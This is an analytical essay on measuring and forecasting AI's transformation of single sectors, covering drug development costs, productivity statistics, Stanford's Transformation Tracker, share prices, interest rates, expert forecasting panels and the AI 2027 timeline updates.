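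Sales come later still. Murphy and colleagues asked a panel of experts to forecast what share of 2040 sales of recently approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected at least half, and the most pessimistic quarter expected less than 10%. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the median forecast was 25% among the experts, 15% among the public and 45% among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Drug discovery was the only topic on which the superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did.

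A drug that wins approval in 2038 after 12.5 years of work would have started in about 2025. By the time its sales showed that AI had changed research, the change would be more than a decade old. Sales also depend on prices, patents and how common the disease is, and one blockbuster can dominate a year's sales. The question might not count rentosertib, because Insilico began developing it before the end of 2022. Even a 100% share of sales would not by itself show transformation, because AI could discover every new drug without reducing the cost of any of them.

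### Does better prediction matter more than speed?

Shaywitz, Bender and their co-authors compared the effects of equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage, and found that improving success in clinical trials, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference. An invented example shows why. Each candidate costs $50 million to find and prepare, $25 million to test in Phase 1, $60 million in Phase 2 and $250 million in Phase 3. The success rates for the three phases are 60%, 30% and 60%, which gives about 11 approvals per 100 candidates, within Wellcome's range.

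| What changes | Approvals per 100 candidates | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8 | $1.44 billion | – |
| Research costs half as much | 10.8 | $1.21 billion | 16% |
| Phase 1 success rises to 85% | 15.3 | $1.24 billion | 14% |
| Phase 2 success rises to 40% | 14.4 | $1.19 billion | 18% |
| Phase 2 success rises to 60% | 21.6 | $0.93 billion | 36% |
| Research costs half as much, Phase 1 rises to 85% and Phase 2 to 60% | 30.6 | $0.75 billion | 48% |

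Raising the Phase 2 success rate by ten percentage points saves slightly more than halving the cost of all the early research would. Raising the Phase 1 success rate saves less than you might expect from the extra approvals, because more drugs go on to fail in the expensive later phases. Even in the last row, the overall cost falls by slightly less than half.

Szalay, writing for the OECD, makes the stronger claim that cutting the failure rate of every step by a fifth, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. With eight such steps, the chance of passing them all would nearly double, from 5.8% to 11.1%. The saving would be smaller in practice, because projects that survive longer also cost more. Szalay agrees that in the earliest stages, saving money on experiments matters more than avoiding failures.

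The case for prediction is convincing on cost, but speed also matters. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis can't wait 12 years, and money tied up in a slow trial earns nothing. Running trials may offer the most room to save time, but Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI will help mainly with statistics and paperwork, not with the costly work of setting up hundreds of sites and enrolling patients.

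A prediction also has to come early enough to lower costs. Suppose AI could split candidates into a better half with a 45% chance of passing Phase 2 and a worse half with a 15% chance. If the company in the example dropped the worse half after Phase 1, its cost per approved drug would rise to $1.56 billion, because it would discard research it had already paid for. If it could make the same split when choosing targets instead, the cost would fall to $1.10 billion.

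Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, argues that the industry knows least about which targets to choose. Shaywitz quotes her view that it is getting good at making drugs, but often for the wrong targets. She thinks AI can't find the right ones by reasoning alone because researchers haven't yet measured enough of the relevant human biology. Early markers of whether a drug is working would help, but proving that a marker predicts patients' health requires long trials. A company that pays for those trials also helps its competitors, so public funders or disease charities may have to fund them.

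Some companies already try to predict trial results. Enikos' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «δοκιμάζει» φάρμακα σε εικονικούς ασθενείς* (2026) reports that BioinvestGPT used AI to predict the failure of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the failure erased $30 billion of Novartis's market value. But by the FDA's figures, 70% to 75% of drugs don't get past Phase 3, so someone who predicted failure every time would usually be right.

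A public record of predictions, each made before the trial's results come out, would be a much better test. It could cover every drug in Phase 2, including the 99% that AI did not discover, so evidence would build up far faster than for AI-discovered drugs alone. If the drugs that AI rated in the top half succeeded 45% of the time and the others 15%, about 70 trials would be enough to detect the difference at the same significance level and power as before.

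## Can national statistics or market prices reveal change in a single sector?

Hacking scores, software releases and drug approvals each cover one field. National statistics cover every industry, but one sector is usually too small to show up in national totals, and figures for single industries arrive many months late. Market prices react to news within seconds, but they also respond to much besides AI.

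### How much does one sector add to the national total?

Economists use Hulten's theorem to estimate how much one sector's progress matters to a whole economy. It concerns total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, including equipment as well as labour. A sector's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its weight multiplied by its own productivity growth. The formula in Baqaee and Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2017) amounts to

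*national productivity growth* = λ₁*g*₁ + λ₂*g*₂ + … + λₙ*g*ₙ

where *g* is a sector's productivity growth and its weight, λ, is its sales divided by the country's GDP.

Suppose a sector with a weight of 1% doubles its productivity in four years. With continuous compounding, that is growth of about 17% a year, which adds about 0.17 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. Ordinary variation is much larger. US total factor productivity grew by 1.5% in 2024, according to Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, and by 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). That drop of 0.7 points is about four times the sector's contribution. To offset it by doubling productivity in four years, a sector would need a weight of about 4%, roughly that of American electricity production.

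A sector could meet the working definition of transformation and add even less to the national figure. If labour makes up 60% of its costs, and AI halves the labour needed per unit over five years while other costs stay the same, total cost per unit falls by 30%. The sector's productivity then rises by about 7% a year, which adds only 0.07 points nationally.

Quarterly figures for output per hour are even noisier. The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2025 US Productivity Growth Rebounds in 2025 Second Quarter* gave annualised growth of 2.4% for the second quarter, after a fall of 1.8% in the first. Five months later, its *Q3 2025 US Productivity Rebounds* gave a revised second-quarter figure of 4.1%, a change ten times as large as the 0.17 points.

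Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes in an economy with perfect competition. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) uses the standard example of a large change, oil, whose sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 as supplies tightened. A further loss of oil therefore did about four times as much damage in 1980 as it would have in 1972. AI could have the opposite effect on a sector's weight. If a sector's productivity doubles and its price halves, but customers buy no more than before, its weight falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the economy gains about 0.5% over the four years instead of 0.7%.

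In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu applied a version of the theorem to AI. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each, and estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The savings come from studies of early chatbots, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effects of today's agents, but it shows how large gains on some tasks can add up to only a small national gain.

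### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

National statistics are better suited to detecting change in the whole economy than in a single sector. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines a singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year. This could happen if computers and software can easily replace labour. Companies could then add computers when workers are scarce, and production would rely increasingly on computing, the input that grows and improves fastest. If computers are a poor substitute for labour, the shortage of workers will limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

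Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. The table also shows which of them the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now uses.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Does Stanford use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (equipment, buildings and software) easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | No, because timely estimates are hard to produce |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Yes |
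| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive, but about a century away | Yes |
| Capital per unit of output rises faster and faster | Negative | No, because it could rise or fall |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Positive, but over a century away | Yes |
| Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth | Negative | Not yet, because it is hard to measure |

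Nordhaus gets the dates by extending past trends, which he acknowledges is a primitive way to forecast. In the model, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At its recent pace, the US would reach that share around 2100. All six tests could also stay negative while AI transformed software or accounting.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) presents the Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 American series for signs of explosive growth. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

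| Evidence | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of the price of electronics, and its highest share in any sector, both counted along the whole supply chain |
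| Contradictory | None |

To set the thresholds, Stanford fits a straight trend line to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last. It then simulates many alternative histories and, for each, the values that would follow if the series had stayed near its 2010 level. These values give the range expected without a transformation. If the average for the latest year is at or above the 80th percentile of that range, it counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and at or above the 95th, as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence.

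Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each series would have a 20% chance of reaching at least the mild level, so we should expect two or three of the 12 to do so. Six did, but three of them concern software or information equipment, so those three aren't independent of each other. Real interest rates moved from neutral to mild between the spring and July. Stanford finds no decisive evidence of transformation.

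### Why does the capital share score "strong" when productivity does not?

The 2010 baseline explains much of the "strong" score. Suppose capital's share of income was 40% in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 points a year since the 1990s, and that the simulated range has a standard deviation of 2 points. By 2026 the share would be 44.8%, or 2.4 standard deviations above the 2010 level. The 95th percentile is only about 1.6 standard deviations above that level, so the series would score "strong" even without modern AI.

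The tracker uses productivity's growth rate, so the reading stays neutral if productivity keeps rising at its old pace. A steady trend can therefore push the capital share past the threshold but can't do the same for productivity growth.

Stanford chose this baseline because it considers a lasting trend towards capital to be evidence in itself. That makes sense for a transformation that takes many decades, but it makes the capital share a poor sign of recent AI's effects. Nordhaus found that the share was already rising in the 1990s and noted that some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or mismeasurement. Measured capital income also includes depreciation, so heavy spending on chips that soon become obsolete could raise the share without saving any labour. Stanford could add a second score that compares each series with an extrapolation of its earlier trend, to show whether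 the trend has changed.

### Productivity in single industries

Industry figures avoid the problem that a single sector has little weight in national totals. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, output per worker grew by 13.7% in the American information sector, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) suggests that AI may be the reason. Software publishers, part of this sector, had the fastest productivity growth in 2025 of the 30 service industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026).

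To halve labour per unit in five years, productivity has to grow by 14.9% a year. Both series come close:

| Series | Usual growth per year | Latest annual growth | Five-year fall in labour per unit at the usual rate | Five-year fall at the latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sector, output per worker | 7.7% | 13.7% | 31% | 47% |
| Software publishers, output per hour | 9.7% | 12.9% | 37% | 45% |

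But at their long-run rate of productivity growth, software publishers would get most of the way to a halving without AI. Their productivity grew by only 4.0% in 2024, so average growth over 2024 and 2025 was 8.4%, below the long-run rate. The faster growth in 2025 may just have made up for slow growth in 2024.

The information sector also includes data centres, which produce a lot with few workers. A boom in renting out computing power would raise the sector's output per worker even if its programmers and journalists worked as before. The figures would then reflect sales of AI more than its use.

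The industry figures are slow too. The bureau published its 2025 figures for software publishers in August 2026. If AI began to transform an industry in January 2026, the first full year of data would probably arrive about 20 months later. Figures for total factor productivity by industry take longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released the 2024 figures in December 2025, in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), and revised them three months later.

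Some industries have no such figures. In August 2026 the bureau stopped publishing labour productivity for accounting and bookkeeping because its source data had changed. Accounting is highly exposed to AI, so this is one of the series forecasters most need.

### Producer prices and profit margins

The bureau usually calculates an industry's output by dividing its sales by a price index. If sales rise by 5% and the index falls by 7%, measured output rises by 13%. If the index should have stayed flat, output really rose by only 5%. Such errors are likely for software, because someone has to decide how much cheaper a program has become when its price stays the same but it gains new AI features.

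Producer prices, which are what businesses charge for their output, can also be a signal in their own right. They come out monthly and should fall if AI cuts costs and firms compete. But firms may keep the savings as profit instead. In the imaginary manual-writing industry, each manual takes 80 hours of labour at $50 an hour, or $4,000. Suppose publishers sell it for $4,400, and AI then halves the labour needed and costs $200 per manual.

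| | Price | Cost | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $4,400 | $4,000 | 9% |
| Publishers keep all the savings | $4,400 | $2,200 | 50% |
| Publishers share the savings with customers | $3,300 | $2,200 | 33% |
| Competition passes on all the savings | $2,420 | $2,200 | 9% |

The cost per unit falls by 45% in every case, but someone who watched only prices would miss this in the second row, as would someone who watched only margins in the last. Price and margin are much more informative together, because multiplying the price by one minus the profit margin gives the cost per unit. However, most companies report one margin for many products, so this calculation works well only for firms that specialise.

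Labour costs per unit suggest a different conclusion about software than productivity does. They fell by only 0.9% at software publishers in 2025, compared with a long-run average fall of 4.2% a year, because hourly pay and benefits rose by 11.9%. If they kept falling by 0.9% a year, they would take more than 75 years to halve. The pay figures include bonuses and severance payments, so one unusual year could distort them.

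### Did Chegg's share price lead or follow?

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it can move before output or employment changes. But investors may not know whether AI will raise or lower profits. Shares in the manual publishers would rise sharply if the publishers kept the savings from AI, and might barely move if competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers. The shares would fall sharply if manufacturers used AI to write their own manuals.

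Chegg, an American company that sells homework help to students, lost business to ChatGPT early on. It noticed no effect on new accounts in the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but student interest in the chatbot jumped in March. On 1 May 2023 Chegg told investors that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers, and the next day its shares lost nearly half their value. Revenue fell from about $767 million in 2022 to $716 million in 2023 and $618 million in 2024.

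The share price crashed after students had changed their behaviour but before most of the fall in revenue. A survey of students in March or April could have given an earlier warning. Investors also underestimated the damage, since by the end of 2024 the shares had lost more than three quarters of their post-crash value.

Chegg's shares had also lost nearly half their value in one day in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when the company issued a weak forecast as pandemic demand faded. A warning system based on a 40% fall would have flagged both drops. Chegg is also well known because it did so badly, so to estimate a false-alarm rate, researchers would have to include companies whose shares fell on fears of AI and later recovered.

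A better test would compare many companies that are similar except in how easily AI could replace their product, and check whether their share prices diverge after each major model release. Even then, prices would mainly reflect which companies investors expect to lose customers. For example, we can't infer from Chegg's decline how much labour a tutor needs per lesson.

### The argument from interest rates

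Stanford tracks real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, partly because of an argument that Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlin formalised in 2025. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Either belief should therefore raise long-term rates. In a simple version,

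*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their spending, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. On this view, low long-term rates are evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

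Critics doubt that bond prices reflect such beliefs so clearly. Investors who expect explosive growth may control too little money to move the market, and it is hard to profit from a bet on extinction. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push interest rates down. The return on capital could also fall if machines are poor substitutes for labour, a possibility that Nordhaus traces to John Maynard Keynes.

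Rates can also rise for other reasons, such as government deficits. AI companies that borrow heavily to build data centres may push rates up even if their products later disappoint. The tracker's move from neutral to mild could reflect any of these causes.

A single sector's effect on interest rates would be tiny in any case. If investors correctly expected one sector to add 0.17 percentage points a year to growth, the formula with γ at 1 implies that interest rates would rise by only 0.17 points. Bond yields can move that much in a week, and the rise wouldn't show which sector was responsible.

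## Which indicators have forecasters used, and which have they neglected?

Forecasters have mostly predicted test scores, how widely people will use AI, and what will happen to jobs and growth across the whole economy. They have rarely predicted how much labour or money it will take to produce a finished piece of work in a single sector, although the working definition of transformation depends on this.

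### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. By November the panel had 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions as the experts, in roughly monthly surveys called waves.

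On many questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, and saw a 25% chance that the share would be below 9%. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey showed panelists a starting level of 2%, which came from an early version of a study. The later version implied about 4.1%. The forecast is nine times the first figure and a little over four times the second. We can't tell which increase the experts had in mind, or whether they would have forecast a higher share if shown the later figure.

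Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a late 2025 survey wave that asked about scores on a hard programming test, the capacity of large data centres, the market value of AI companies per employee, and junior hiring at 15 large technology companies. People with at most a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at these 15 companies, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Market value per employee was forecast to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030, which could happen because AI does more of the work or just because investors become more enthusiastic.

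Other waves have included even broader questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers forecasts of deaths from infectious disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction under slow or rapid AI progress.

One early question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. This treated a predicted share of panelists as a probability. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and everyone else something slower would answer 23%, while thinking there is almost no chance that the panel as a whole will call progress rapid. Readers objected, and comments on the institute's *Introducing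 LEAP* thank it for correcting both the post and the full report.

### How accurate has the panel been?

Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, so there is little to grade yet, but its forecasts of test scores have already turned out too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved 3 between them. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 62%, so the score could easily have jumped by chance, which makes the test a poor choice for a five-year forecast.

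The panel did no better with METR's measure of task length, which has more data behind it. In April and May 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2026.

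The institute had reported the same bias in September 2025, when it found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and the understanding of long texts (QuALITY).

These misses have changed the panel's wider expectations only slightly. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. The survey defined general AI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters by 0.4. These small changes may be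 reasonable, since a high score on a programming test needn't lead to a large change in society. Questions about sectors could show whether it does, but the panel has asked few of them.

### Economists expect better AI and an ordinary economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours, and about one in forty of the invited experts ended up in the final sample. They weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited.

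Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, which would make it technically possible to transform several sectors. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and moderate progress a 47% chance. The table shows their median forecasts for 2030.

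| | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour, per year | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 10.1% | 24.2% |

In these forecasts, rapid progress adds 1.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That could come from every sector improving slightly faster, or from about a tenth of the economy halving its labour per unit of output in five years while the rest carries on as before. The two outcomes are very different for people who work in that tenth, but they produce almost the same national figure, so answers to the question don't show which one forecasters expect.

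The survey did ask each respondent to rank ten of 43 occupational groups by how employment would change between 2025 and 2030. Economists were most confident of growth in personal services, care and health, and expected declines among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Their rankings were unrelated to Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. The economists may have been thinking about demand, population ageing and older kinds of automation, which affect employment but not exposure scores. Whatever the explanation, the mismatch is a reason not to use exposure scores as a proxy for expert forecasts of employment.

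Karger and colleagues also found that most of the economists' disagreement about AI's economic effects was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how good AI will get, which is a common explanation. If that's right, better tests of AI's abilities won't settle much. Economists who agree that AI can do a paralegal's tasks could still disagree about whether law firms will need fewer hours per case, and only records of those hours would show who is right.

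### Metaculus on jobs

Metaculus, a forecasting platform where anyone can make predictions and the best forecasters build public track records, comes closer to forecasting single sectors. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* continuously updates its forecasts for the American workforce. In late 2026, the median forecast was that total employment would be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose projections largely leave out AI, expects growth of about 3% over the decade.

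Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported forecasts that the most AI-exposed occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed would grow by 4.6%. These figures are not evidence that exposure predicts job losses, because the "most vulnerable" group consists of the three occupational categories for which forecasters expect the largest falls. It would therefore have a larger forecast decline than the others whatever its exposure. Forecasters expected some of the largest falls among software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives.

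We also can't tell from a 17% loss of jobs whether AI has transformed the work. Labour per unit of output would fall by just 17% if output in those occupations stayed the same, but it would halve if output grew by two thirds. Metaculus has a question on national labour productivity, but its occupational questions cover only the number of jobs.

Two features of the project are worth copying. Metaculus asks for forecasts of employment if AI stops improving and, separately, if the economy keeps growing. Comparing these with the main forecast would show how much of the expected decline forecasters attribute to AI and how much to a possible recession, but Metaculus hasn't published the comparison yet. It also requires its five professional forecasters to explain their reasoning. One of them, Patrick Molgaard, argues that displacement will lag behind ability. He notes that it took five years for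 half the jobs in photographic processing to disappear after digital cameras had made the work nearly obsolete.

Data from an annual government survey will settle the occupational questions. This is a weakness because the government advises caution in using the survey to measure trends.

### How well did AI 2027 predict 2025?

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI agents automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Unlike most scenarios, it includes enough numbers for people to check its accuracy.

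Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, checked its predictions in February 2026. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Forecasters in a separate survey made similar errors. They predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 81%, and underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

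In these cases, forecasters overestimated a test score and underestimated what customers would pay, which suggests that they should predict both.

The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the first method is better, but they published all the individual grades, so readers can combine them differently. They also graded their own work, so an outside check would be useful.

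A forecast is hard to grade if nobody measured the starting point. The scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research had this problem. The forecasters later decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had originally thought. Progress was therefore behind schedule, with the actual level at the end of the year about where the scenario had started.

### From task length to labour uplift and revenue

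The AI Futures Project changed the inputs to its quantitative model during 2026. At first, the group relied mainly on METR's task lengths, which it extrapolated to estimate when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. The group defines this as AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Eli Lifland's median |
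|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First update of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Part of the first revision came from new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of task lengths from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may well have been right, but changing the threshold when a new model comes out makes the forecast harder to test.

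In August the group added two methods to its extrapolation of task length, which is an ability measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate a process measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The other new method extrapolates a use measure, the revenue of the leading AI company.

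The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help at all. If *U* is today's uplift, *T* the uplift at full automation and *D* the doubling time in months, then

months remaining = *D* × log₂((*T* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's August values were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall forecast was half a year earlier, partly because the full model lets automation speed up further progress.

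The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2x, the top of the range from METR's trial | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4x, the average in an April survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months, an estimate based on Anthropic's surveys | 15 | November 2027 |
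| Full automation needs 32x, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about today's uplift changes the answer by 20 months, more than either of the other assumptions. That uplift is also very hard to measure. METR's trial probably understated it, and Anthropic's staff may overstate it.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues call somewhat encouraging. I would give this agreement little weight because the same person chose the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced those choices.

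### The November revision

On 10 November 2026 the group brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because METR had judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for most of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This fits METR's figures, which imply that progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, since 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

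Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that general AI will arrive before 2028. This is a big change for Lifland, whose median date in August for automating coding alone was 2030.

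They used several methods to reach these dates:

- Extrapolating the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertainty.
- Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extrapolating researchers' own estimates of labour uplift gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

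The last method is the least convincing. It keeps only futures to which the model had given a very low probability, so the result depends on unusual combinations of assumptions. When the authors also required an acceleration of only 1.2x in May, which they considered plausible, the dates moved later. They say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. They also had not worked out why the old model was wrong.

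METR's uncertainty about its estimate matters more. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x implies that AI multiplies progress by between about 1.2 and 2.1. The low end would have been unsurprising under the old model. The evidence favours faster progress, but an event that the old model gave a 4% chance is a weaker reason to abandon that model when it is so uncertain whether the event happened.

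Outsiders also can't check much of that evidence because Anthropic redacted it. Cotra, who saw only the public version, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz regretted the redactions and stressed the wide uncertainty, but thought that AI progress had obviously sped up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report at face value and shifted strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting this to lead to an intelligence explosion. All three were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

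In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) objects to the extrapolations themselves, comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, task lengths estimated from test scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents managed in real work, and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 100. The gap with OpenAI's data grew between June and October.

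Some of this gap may come from which tasks researchers choose to give to agents. AI research could also speed up a lot even if agents reliably finish only short tasks, as long as they finish thousands of them. But Naam's comparison is a good reason not to convert the length of the tasks agents complete on a test directly into time saved at work.

### What have forecasters left out?

| Kind of measure | What forecasters have predicted | What is mostly missing |
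|---|---|---|
| Ability | Scores in mathematics and programming, task length | Tests of finished work in one occupation |
| Use | Work hours assisted by AI, AI companies' revenue, electricity use | Share of one sector's work done by AI |
| Process | Coding uplift at AI companies, national output per hour | Time, labour or cost per finished result |
| Output | A Millennium Prize Problem, sales of AI-discovered drugs, cybercrime losses, GDP | Finished results per hour or dollar |
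| Employment | Jobs by occupation, junior hiring, graduate unemployment | Jobs and output in the same sector |

Some forecasts do take cost into account, but as a condition that AI must meet rather than something to predict for a sector. The panel's definition of general AI has a cost limit, and Karger and colleagues counted an ability as achieved only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. An AI that cost five times as much as human labour could meet the panel's definition without making any product cheaper.

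Forecasters have almost entirely neglected cycle time, the time from starting a piece of work to finishing it. Yet drug companies, software teams and security departments already record it, and it often changes before annual output does. A forecast that the median time to repair a known security flaw will fall from 87 days to 40 would be easy to check, though it would still need to be paired with a question about labour.

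Coding uplift is the clearest exception to forecasters' neglect of process measures. An uplift of 2x means a given amount of coding takes half as much labour, so by Kokotajlo's estimate AI had halved the labour needed for coding, one step of software work, at AI companies by August 2026. The group used this number only as the starting point for forecasting something else, but it could also have forecast when labour per finished release would halve at ordinary software companies.

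Forecasters set some thresholds in advance, since a question needs clear rules before anyone can score it, but they rarely state what they will conclude if an indicator crosses a given level. Kokotajlo does this with his target of 20x, which makes it more useful than most. Companies' predictions tend to be less precise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would be better if it were more precise and included intermediate predictions that people could check before powerful AI arrives.

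In the imaginary example of the manual writers, it might be useful to ask forecasters how many paid hours per accepted manual 50 named publishers will report in 2027, 2028 and 2030, given a measured starting figure of 80. Forecasters could also commit to a rule, such as doubling the probability they assign to transformation if the 2027 figure is below 70. We would know by 2028 whether they had followed the rule and by 2030 whether it was a good one.

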